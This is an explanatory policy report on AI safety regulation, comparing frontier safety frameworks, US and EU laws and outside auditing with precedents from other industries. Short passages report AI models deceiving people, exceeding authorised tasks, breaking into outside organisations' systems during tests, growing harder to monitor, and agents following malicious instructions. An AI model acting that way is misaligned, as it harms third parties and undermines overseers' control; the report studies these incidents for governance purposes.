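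There is even less agreement on what care requires for chatbots. According to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the family of a user named Shamblin alleges that OpenAI was negligent because ChatGPT kept validating him while it accumulated information about his suicidal thoughts. A jury has no standard for deciding when the program should have stopped. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states filed separate suits in October that share large identical passages. Their courts could reach eight different answers, and a developer would have to design for the strictest.

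Four campaign groups reject the industry's practice altogether. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in California against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, they allege that no reliable method of controlling the companies' AI systems exists. They cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

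This goes beyond *The T.J. Hooper*, where a cheap radio would have saved the barges and the court only had to decide that the owner should have bought one. If the groups are right, a judge cannot order the developers to install the missing safeguard and would have to decide whether they may continue without it. Under Hand's formula, the judge would then weigh the loss from stopping against a catastrophe whose probability nobody can measure, and judges may well prefer to leave that decision to legislators.

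## Frontier safety frameworks: from company policy to legal duty

AI developers wrote their own safety rules before legislators took up the issue. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By the end of 2025, the EU, California and New York had all adopted rules calling for large developers to have one. The two American laws mostly require a company to follow its own framework and let it decide what to commit to.

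### What one framework contains

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It describes four capability thresholds, each an ability that would call for stronger protection if a model had it:

- significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe
- standing in for the few hundred specialists who could invent new weapons of this kind
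- sabotaging the sensitive systems it works in, for instance by corrupting the training of its successors
- automating or dramatically speeding up research, which Anthropic for now assesses only for research on AI itself

The research threshold has the most exact definition. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and at double speed it would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

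Under the policy, staff gather evidence and publish a report every three to six months, arguing how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. The policy has no list of tests with pass marks. In 2024, Anthropic gave up tests fixed in advance because they could miss new risks and its most accurate tests changed often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August bases its argument about sabotage on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that known misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, should cause little harm. In the same report, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment.

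For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. To guard against amateur weapon-makers, Anthropic promises to keep filters on its models' answers, controls on who can bypass them, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, known as jailbreaks. For automated research, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for misconduct by employees or AI systems. The industry-wide recommendation at that threshold is much stricter, asking that a developer be able to show that even a hostile state could not steal the model, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

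The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission. A report needs the approval of the board and the trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose much of the danger anyway. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The policy gives nobody outside the company a veto over a release.

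### From a promise to a fine

| Step | What the developer must do | Who can penalise it | Maximum penalty | What it still decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Nothing by law; it promised to pause if safeguards fell behind | Nobody under the policy | None | Everything, including amendments |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Nothing by law; signatories promised to publish a framework | Nobody | None | Thresholds, tests and safeguards |
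| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice of July 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Its own criteria for acceptable risk, which the Commission can challenge |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it and report critical incidents | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | Thresholds, safeguards and whether to release |
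| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Thresholds, safeguards and whether to release |

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

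Nobody could enforce the commitments. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, and the evaluator METR counted 12 companies with published policies at the end of 2025. But the commitments turned one company's practice into an industry expectation. They also gave legislators a format that companies had already accepted, which made it harder for those companies to call the idea unworkable.

### The EU Code of Practice

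The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations falls into this category. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks these providers must address. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains how to address them.

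The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework in which it sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time of release. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), four jobs must be assigned within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

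Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the Act's duties either way. The Commission and the member states judged the Code adequate in August 2025, so a signatory can use it to demonstrate compliance. Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. A company that does not sign has to show that its own method is adequate, and can expect more questions. The Commission may also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

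Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Meta must still comply with the Act, so the Code seems to constrain companies more than its voluntary status suggests.

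The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. The evaluation unit is small, with 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

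*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to help with testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

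In an open letter, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow these early steps with evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. They pointed out that the heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used. Without a way to verify these declarations, the Office may not know which models to examine.

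### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework on catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain types. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and manages risks from using them internally.

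The first item on the statute's list is how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". SB 53 names no particular standard, unlike the federal crib rule, which cites a specific edition of one. A developer could build its framework around ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, or briefly explain why neither is much use for its models. If a committee later writes a good test for dangerous capabilities, a company that ignores it will at least be expected to explain why.

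The law's force comes from two other provisions. A company must follow the framework it has published, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Commitments that used to be voluntary are therefore legally binding until the company withdraws them.

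California's maximum fine, $1 million per violation, is small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would lose €50 million by delaying a model for a month to finish a safeguard its framework requires. The EU's maximum fine for that developer is €600 million, so even a one-in-four chance of paying it costs €150 million on average, and the delay is worthwhile. California's fine for one violation would not justify the delay even if the company were certain to pay it. To justify the delay, the state would have to find dozens of violations, or the company would have to fear something else, such as bad publicity or a lawsuit like California's over the Hugging Face attack.

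New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and creates a state office to oversee them.

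Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which defends mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument against writing pass marks into a statute, but it doesn't remove the incentive to promise little, which also arises in court. SB 53 limits this by listing the subjects a framework must address, but a vague answer may satisfy the list.

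### Standards and evaluators in the federal bills

Several federal proposals would go further. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a broader package called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

| Proposal | Who sets the requirements | Who evaluates | Power to stop a release |
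|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for frameworks | Private organisations with a federal licence, for the largest developers | Not among the main provisions in the sponsors' summary |
| Senate draft | A general duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Still in dispute | The government could block a model, and the company could challenge this in court |
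| Anthropic's draft | Not settled; Anthropic is revising the text | Outside evaluators, who would need no licence | The government would first have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent |

The FRONTIER Act would change the American approach most, because the Commerce Department could reject a framework with inadequate commitments. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which officials could adjust, and published frameworks much like California's. Consensus standards would probably enter through the department's rules, since federal agencies generally have to use such standards where suitable ones exist, but there are still very few for dangerous AI capabilities. OpenAI supports the bill's independent reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

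*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate draft, drawing on a Reuters report from September. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating it with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and no text was public. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. A duty of care would resemble negligence law, and without a recognised standard, the government and the courts would have to decide case by case what it requires.

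Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. That month, The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill in Congress. The dispute over licences matters because a developer would normally choose and pay its evaluator, so an evaluator that fails a model may lose the customer. If a regulator can withdraw its licence, the evaluator also has a reason not to be lenient, as laboratories recognised by OSHA do. The argument against licences is that few organisations can do this work, and a slow licensing office could leave developers with nobody to hire.

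A national law might also override state ones. The House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the act itself is meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. The Senate draft would also override state laws, as would parts of Anthropic's, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough". The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again.

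### Do companies keep their own rules?

Anthropic's record offers some of the best evidence, because the company publishes its amendments and some of its lapses. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The admission is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged the risk minimal, and it extended the interval to six months because the short deadline had led to rushed testing. That reason is plausible, but a company with an outside regulator would have had to persuade the regulator of it.

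On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy again so that its next level of security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it announced that it had put that level in place.

Version 3.0, released in February 2026, made the largest change. It dropped the earlier commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. A manufacturer that pays for a safety measure alone faces the same prisoners' dilemma. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it does not yet match them. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

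*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI had already moved in this direction in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that all the laboratories would share, though Anthropic disputes the measure they suggested.

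Some revisions made the frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review and approve the reviewers, and in July it committed to disclosing every redaction in its public reports. But the July version also narrowed who must see the unredacted report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

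### A threshold crossed

The July version also narrowed the research threshold. If AI tools greatly speed up the work but other obstacles keep overall progress steady or slowing, Anthropic does not count the threshold as met. Its August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In the policy's example, a factor of 2 would mean an 81-fold gain in a year, and a factor of 1.97 about a 76-fold gain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

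On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors, in an amended stock-market filing, that the company had met it. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

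A framework that allows for forecasts lets a company act before the damage is done, which is a strength because results from finished models always lag behind the research. But meeting the threshold only obliges Anthropic to carry out its own plans on logging, security and testing, not to stop, and it is "evaluating the implications". An outside review becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic's determination was about its rate of progress and future models, so the start of that duty is open to interpretation, which the policy leaves to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

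### A shelved model and a disputed release

OpenAI gave the clearest sign that internal rules can stop a company from releasing a model. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

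OpenAI gave up a flagship release under heavy competition, so it evidently takes its rules seriously. Still, it set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. It also had commercial as well as safety reasons to give up the release, because an agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a popular model that endangered only people who weren't its customers.

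An earlier release led to the first prominent accusation under SB 53. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company had classed as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. Whoever is right, a state that enforces a company's own framework has to argue with the company about what it means.

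### The incidents of July to October

Between July and October 2026, developers disclosed that models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. METR's August investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covered the case involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four break-ins. In all four, Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Google and Meta also confirmed cases of their own.

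These incidents expose a gap in the frameworks. A developer tests whether a model can break into computers because its framework treats that ability as dangerous, but the test itself then becomes a hazard. Most of the safeguards apply when the public gets access to the model, which is too late if an agent escapes before then. Anthropic had recognised the problem, since its August report discussed how it isolates models during training and testing. In October it reported further unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The suspension came after the harm had occurred and was not triggered by a model crossing a threshold.

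Reporting rules have a similar gap. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California may therefore not require developers to report a break-in that injures nobody. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to 高's Yicai article.

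### Companies that mark their own work

Outside ratings have been low. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ in its December 2025 index and Google DeepMind a C. None of the other five companies scored above a D. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated companies' risk management in July 2025 and gave its highest score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic. Both groups relied largely on published material, so a company could raise its score by writing a better document. Neither rating establishes whether a company followed its framework.

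Critics mainly object that a developer chooses the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and then judges its own performance. GovAI finds that even Anthropic's new reports largely rely on self-reporting. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the participants in its public reward scheme. That may well be a real achievement, but Anthropic set the goal, designed the comparison and decided that it had succeeded.

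Outside reviewers depend on the company's permission. METR (2026) was not paid for its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and let Anthropic review and edit the summary. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. For its next study, METR got much more access and the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster.

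Developers can reasonably defend having written the first frameworks themselves. In 2023 only they had the models, computing power and staff to find out what a dangerous capability looked like, and no regulator could have written a sensible threshold. Boiler insurers were in the same position when they drew up specifications decades before the first state rules. The Seoul commitments and the laws that followed would have had less to build on without Anthropic's policy.

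That answer is weaker now that competent outsiders exist. METR, for example, examined Anthropic's private figures and judged them less reassuring than Anthropic had. These outsiders mainly lack the right to see the evidence and publish what they find. Anthropic itself concludes in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are good enough.

### The Manchester Compact

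Not all governments are ready to take over that job yet. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, reviewed 24 countries and found that most were weaker at evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

Britain wants an international agreement to address some of this. In a statement on 30 November 2026 titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

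If the compact lists only principles, it will be no more enforceable than the Seoul commitments were, although governments rather than companies would be making the promises. Still, California turned much of what companies promised in Seoul into law within 16 months. Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, has not passed a comparable law. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants the international principles first (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*).

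## Measurement and checking: who says a standard was met

Burnham's proposed compact calls for independent checks on AI. Other industries have had outside checkers for more than a century, and much has depended on who picks them, who pays them, and whether anyone checks their work.

### From a requirement to a verdict

Before an inspector can test whether a factory complies with a law against air pollution, somebody must choose a quantity to measure. For factory chimneys in the Indian state of Gujarat, one such quantity is the weight of dust in a cubic metre of gas. A written method explains how to draw gas from the chimney, pass it through a filter and weigh what the filter catches, so that two laboratories get roughly the same answer. The regulator sets a limit, here 150 milligrams, and a tester takes the reading. An accreditor checks whether the tester's staff and instruments are good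 enough, and can withdraw its recognition of the tester if they are not. Inspectors also need to come back, because a factory can turn off its filters the day after it passes.

A standard also needs a rule for handling measurement uncertainty. If the limit for a chimney's emissions is 150 milligrams and a method accurate to within 10 gives a reading of 145, the true figure could be as high as 155. A regulator who accepts this reading gives the factory the benefit of the doubt. Requiring a reading of 140 or less would protect the neighbours instead.

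Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, describe a similar sequence for AI. A law requires fairness, a standard defines it, a procedure sets out how to assess it, software and metrics are used for the assessment, and a certifier confirms the result. Even excellent testing cannot show that a system passes if no standard defines what counts as passing. Agarwal and Nene applied the framework to AI incident reporting and found that most countries had no legal duty to report, no agreed categories, no procedure and no certification.

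Accreditation deals mainly with competence. Laboratories generally have to meet ISO/IEC 17025, which covers areas such as instrument calibration and staff training. Each EU country has a single national accreditor, which may not make a profit or compete with the others. This prevents laboratories from seeking out a lenient accreditor, although manufacturers can usually still look for a lenient laboratory.

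### Breast implants and a certifier that gave notice

Under EU law in the 1990s and 2000s, a company that made breast implants chose and paid its own outside assessor, called a notified body. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, which approved PIP's quality system and a design file that specified a medical silicone gel. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with a much cheaper industrial silicone.

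TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted telling his staff to hide the evidence beforehand. According to the EU's Court of Justice, the certifier never inspected PIP's business records or ordered a test of the implants. The purchase records alone might have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported that unusually many implants were splitting. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

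A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, though it had to act if it saw signs that a device might not comply. Schmitt lost her case in Germany, but a French appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

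PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland too, and the case doesn't prove that the certifier went easy on PIP to keep its fee. But a certifier that visited unannounced and cut open implants, when the rules required neither, would have been more expensive and less pleasant to deal with than its rivals. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices removed this disadvantage by requiring every notified body to visit unannounced at least once every five years and test samples, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

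### The 737 MAX and delegated approval

American aviation law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. The FAA once appointed these engineers, and they reported to it. Under a system that took full effect in 2009, Boeing selected them and its managers supervised them. Roughly 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

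The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. The original safety assessment assumed that MCAS would move it by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could repeat the movement based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about the change. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

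After an investigation, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in 2020. The report cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who answered had perceived undue pressure. An engineer who refuses to sign may delay an aircraft worth billions of dollars to the people who decide on promotions.

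Delegation is defensible because the FAA could hardly hire enough engineers who know each aircraft as well as its designers do, and because airliners became very safe while manufacturers' employees were approving much of the work. Congress kept the system in its 2020 reform, but required the FAA to approve each authorised engineer and banned companies from interfering with them. The FAA also took over the final inspection of every new MAX. In 2025 it let Boeing resume some of these inspections, in alternate weeks.

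Even before the reform, the FAA wrote the requirements and could take back the authority it had delegated. An AI developer that assesses a model under its own frontier safety framework has usually also written the requirements.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat requires some factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state's pollution regulator. Until 2009, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested what would happen if factories neither chose nor paid their auditors.

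The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 factories to a treatment group. The other factories carried on as before. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent technical colleges then visited a random selection of factories and repeated some of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

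Auditors hired by the factories reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit on dust, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit of 150 milligrams. In the treatment group, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they told the truth more often where the factory wasn't paying them, so the difference was due to incentives and not simply to dishonest auditors ending up in one group.

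Independent measurements after the second year also showed pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how much pollution varies between factories). Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator could close them.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurement would achieve alone. It also depended on a regulator willing to use its powers, and on a quantity that another engineer could measure again a few weeks later. Still, randomised tests of how to organise inspection are rare, and Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment itself. The auditors who gave false readings already had the regulator's approval to work as auditors, a detail that matters for AI.

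### AI tests in the place of standards

For AI models, people have not even agreed on what to measure. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and governments treat evaluations as if they were standards, although the evaluations did not come from the kind of process that produces standards. In most fields, people agree on a standard and then design tests to check whether a product meets it, but in AI the test comes first and is used in place of a standard.

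Developers can therefore choose among competing tests, and new ones appear constantly. They may also gain an unearned reputation for expertise. A company that publishes a test for bias or election misinformation suggests that it knows how to handle these subjects, though civil rights lawyers or election officials may know more about them. A political question about how much harm to accept then looks like an engineering problem. Abdu and Jacobs add that good results are also marketing. GPT-4 made headlines by passing the bar exam, although passing the exam is different from practising law.

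They are less convincing about motives. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with testing cars and aircraft. They take this as an argument for delaying regulation. But Amodei was asking for money for measurement so that a testing and auditing regime would work, and a regulator that insisted on using an unreliable test would not protect anyone.

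The order of events isn't damning either. Hartford's boiler specifications came before the engineers' code, and Underwriters Laboratories tested products against requirements it had written itself. Such private tests became more like public standards because other people could examine them, object to them and repeat them. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that industry has often dominated standards committees, so a consensus process would not automatically fix the problem they describe.

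### Government testers

Governments can test models without relying on fees from the developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI and now CAISSI) access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models through voluntary arrangements with developers.

In their first joint tests, the two institutes evaluated OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking, and the ability to write software and do AI research. They also tried to get past Claude's safeguards, and the American testers often succeeded with methods that were already public. Both institutes published their findings. In one set of 40 hacking exercises, o1 solved 45 per cent and the best older model in the comparison solved 35 per cent.

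Those percentages have no pass mark. Neither institute could stop a release, and the British one says it does not aim to designate any system as safe. The tests can still change what a developer does, because the developer learns about weaknesses before its customers do. An outsider cannot tell from the agreements how bad a result would have to be for the developer to hold a model back.

The American arrangements have since become harder to follow. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the text was still unpublished. There are good reasons to keep the test questions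 secret, since developers could train their models on them and some would help someone build a weapon. Those reasons don't justify withholding which models the government tests or what happens after a bad result.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as part of a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

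A government tester also depends on whoever funds it. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about their independence from politics. The centre is supposed to promote American AI as well as test it. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without an agreement because anyone can download them. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. The figure may well be right, but readers would have more reason to trust it if the centre had no stake in which country's models did better.

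### Who may certify, and who may evaluate

ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for auditors who certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of management systems generally. That standard bars certifiers from consulting on systems they certify and requires someone other than the auditors to make the final decision. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that the audit team must understand AI technology, its risks and the relevant law. It also governs how long an audit should take, which matters because certifiers that compete on price are tempted to shorten their visits.

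National accreditors can apply these rules by reading a certifier's files and watching its auditors at work. This should weed out auditors who know nothing about AI. But the organisation that wants the certificate still chooses and pays the certifier, and nobody routinely sends a second team to repeat the audit. Gujarat's experiment changed both arrangements.

The FRONTIER Act would go further and license the evaluators of the largest developers' models. Hadfield and Clark (*Regulatory Markets*, 2023) suggest that governments license private regulators, set the results they must achieve, and require developers to buy oversight from one of them. Competition would encourage the private regulators to find cheaper and better methods. It could equally encourage them to be lenient if the government can't measure results well enough to notice, which is mostly the case for rare catastrophes.

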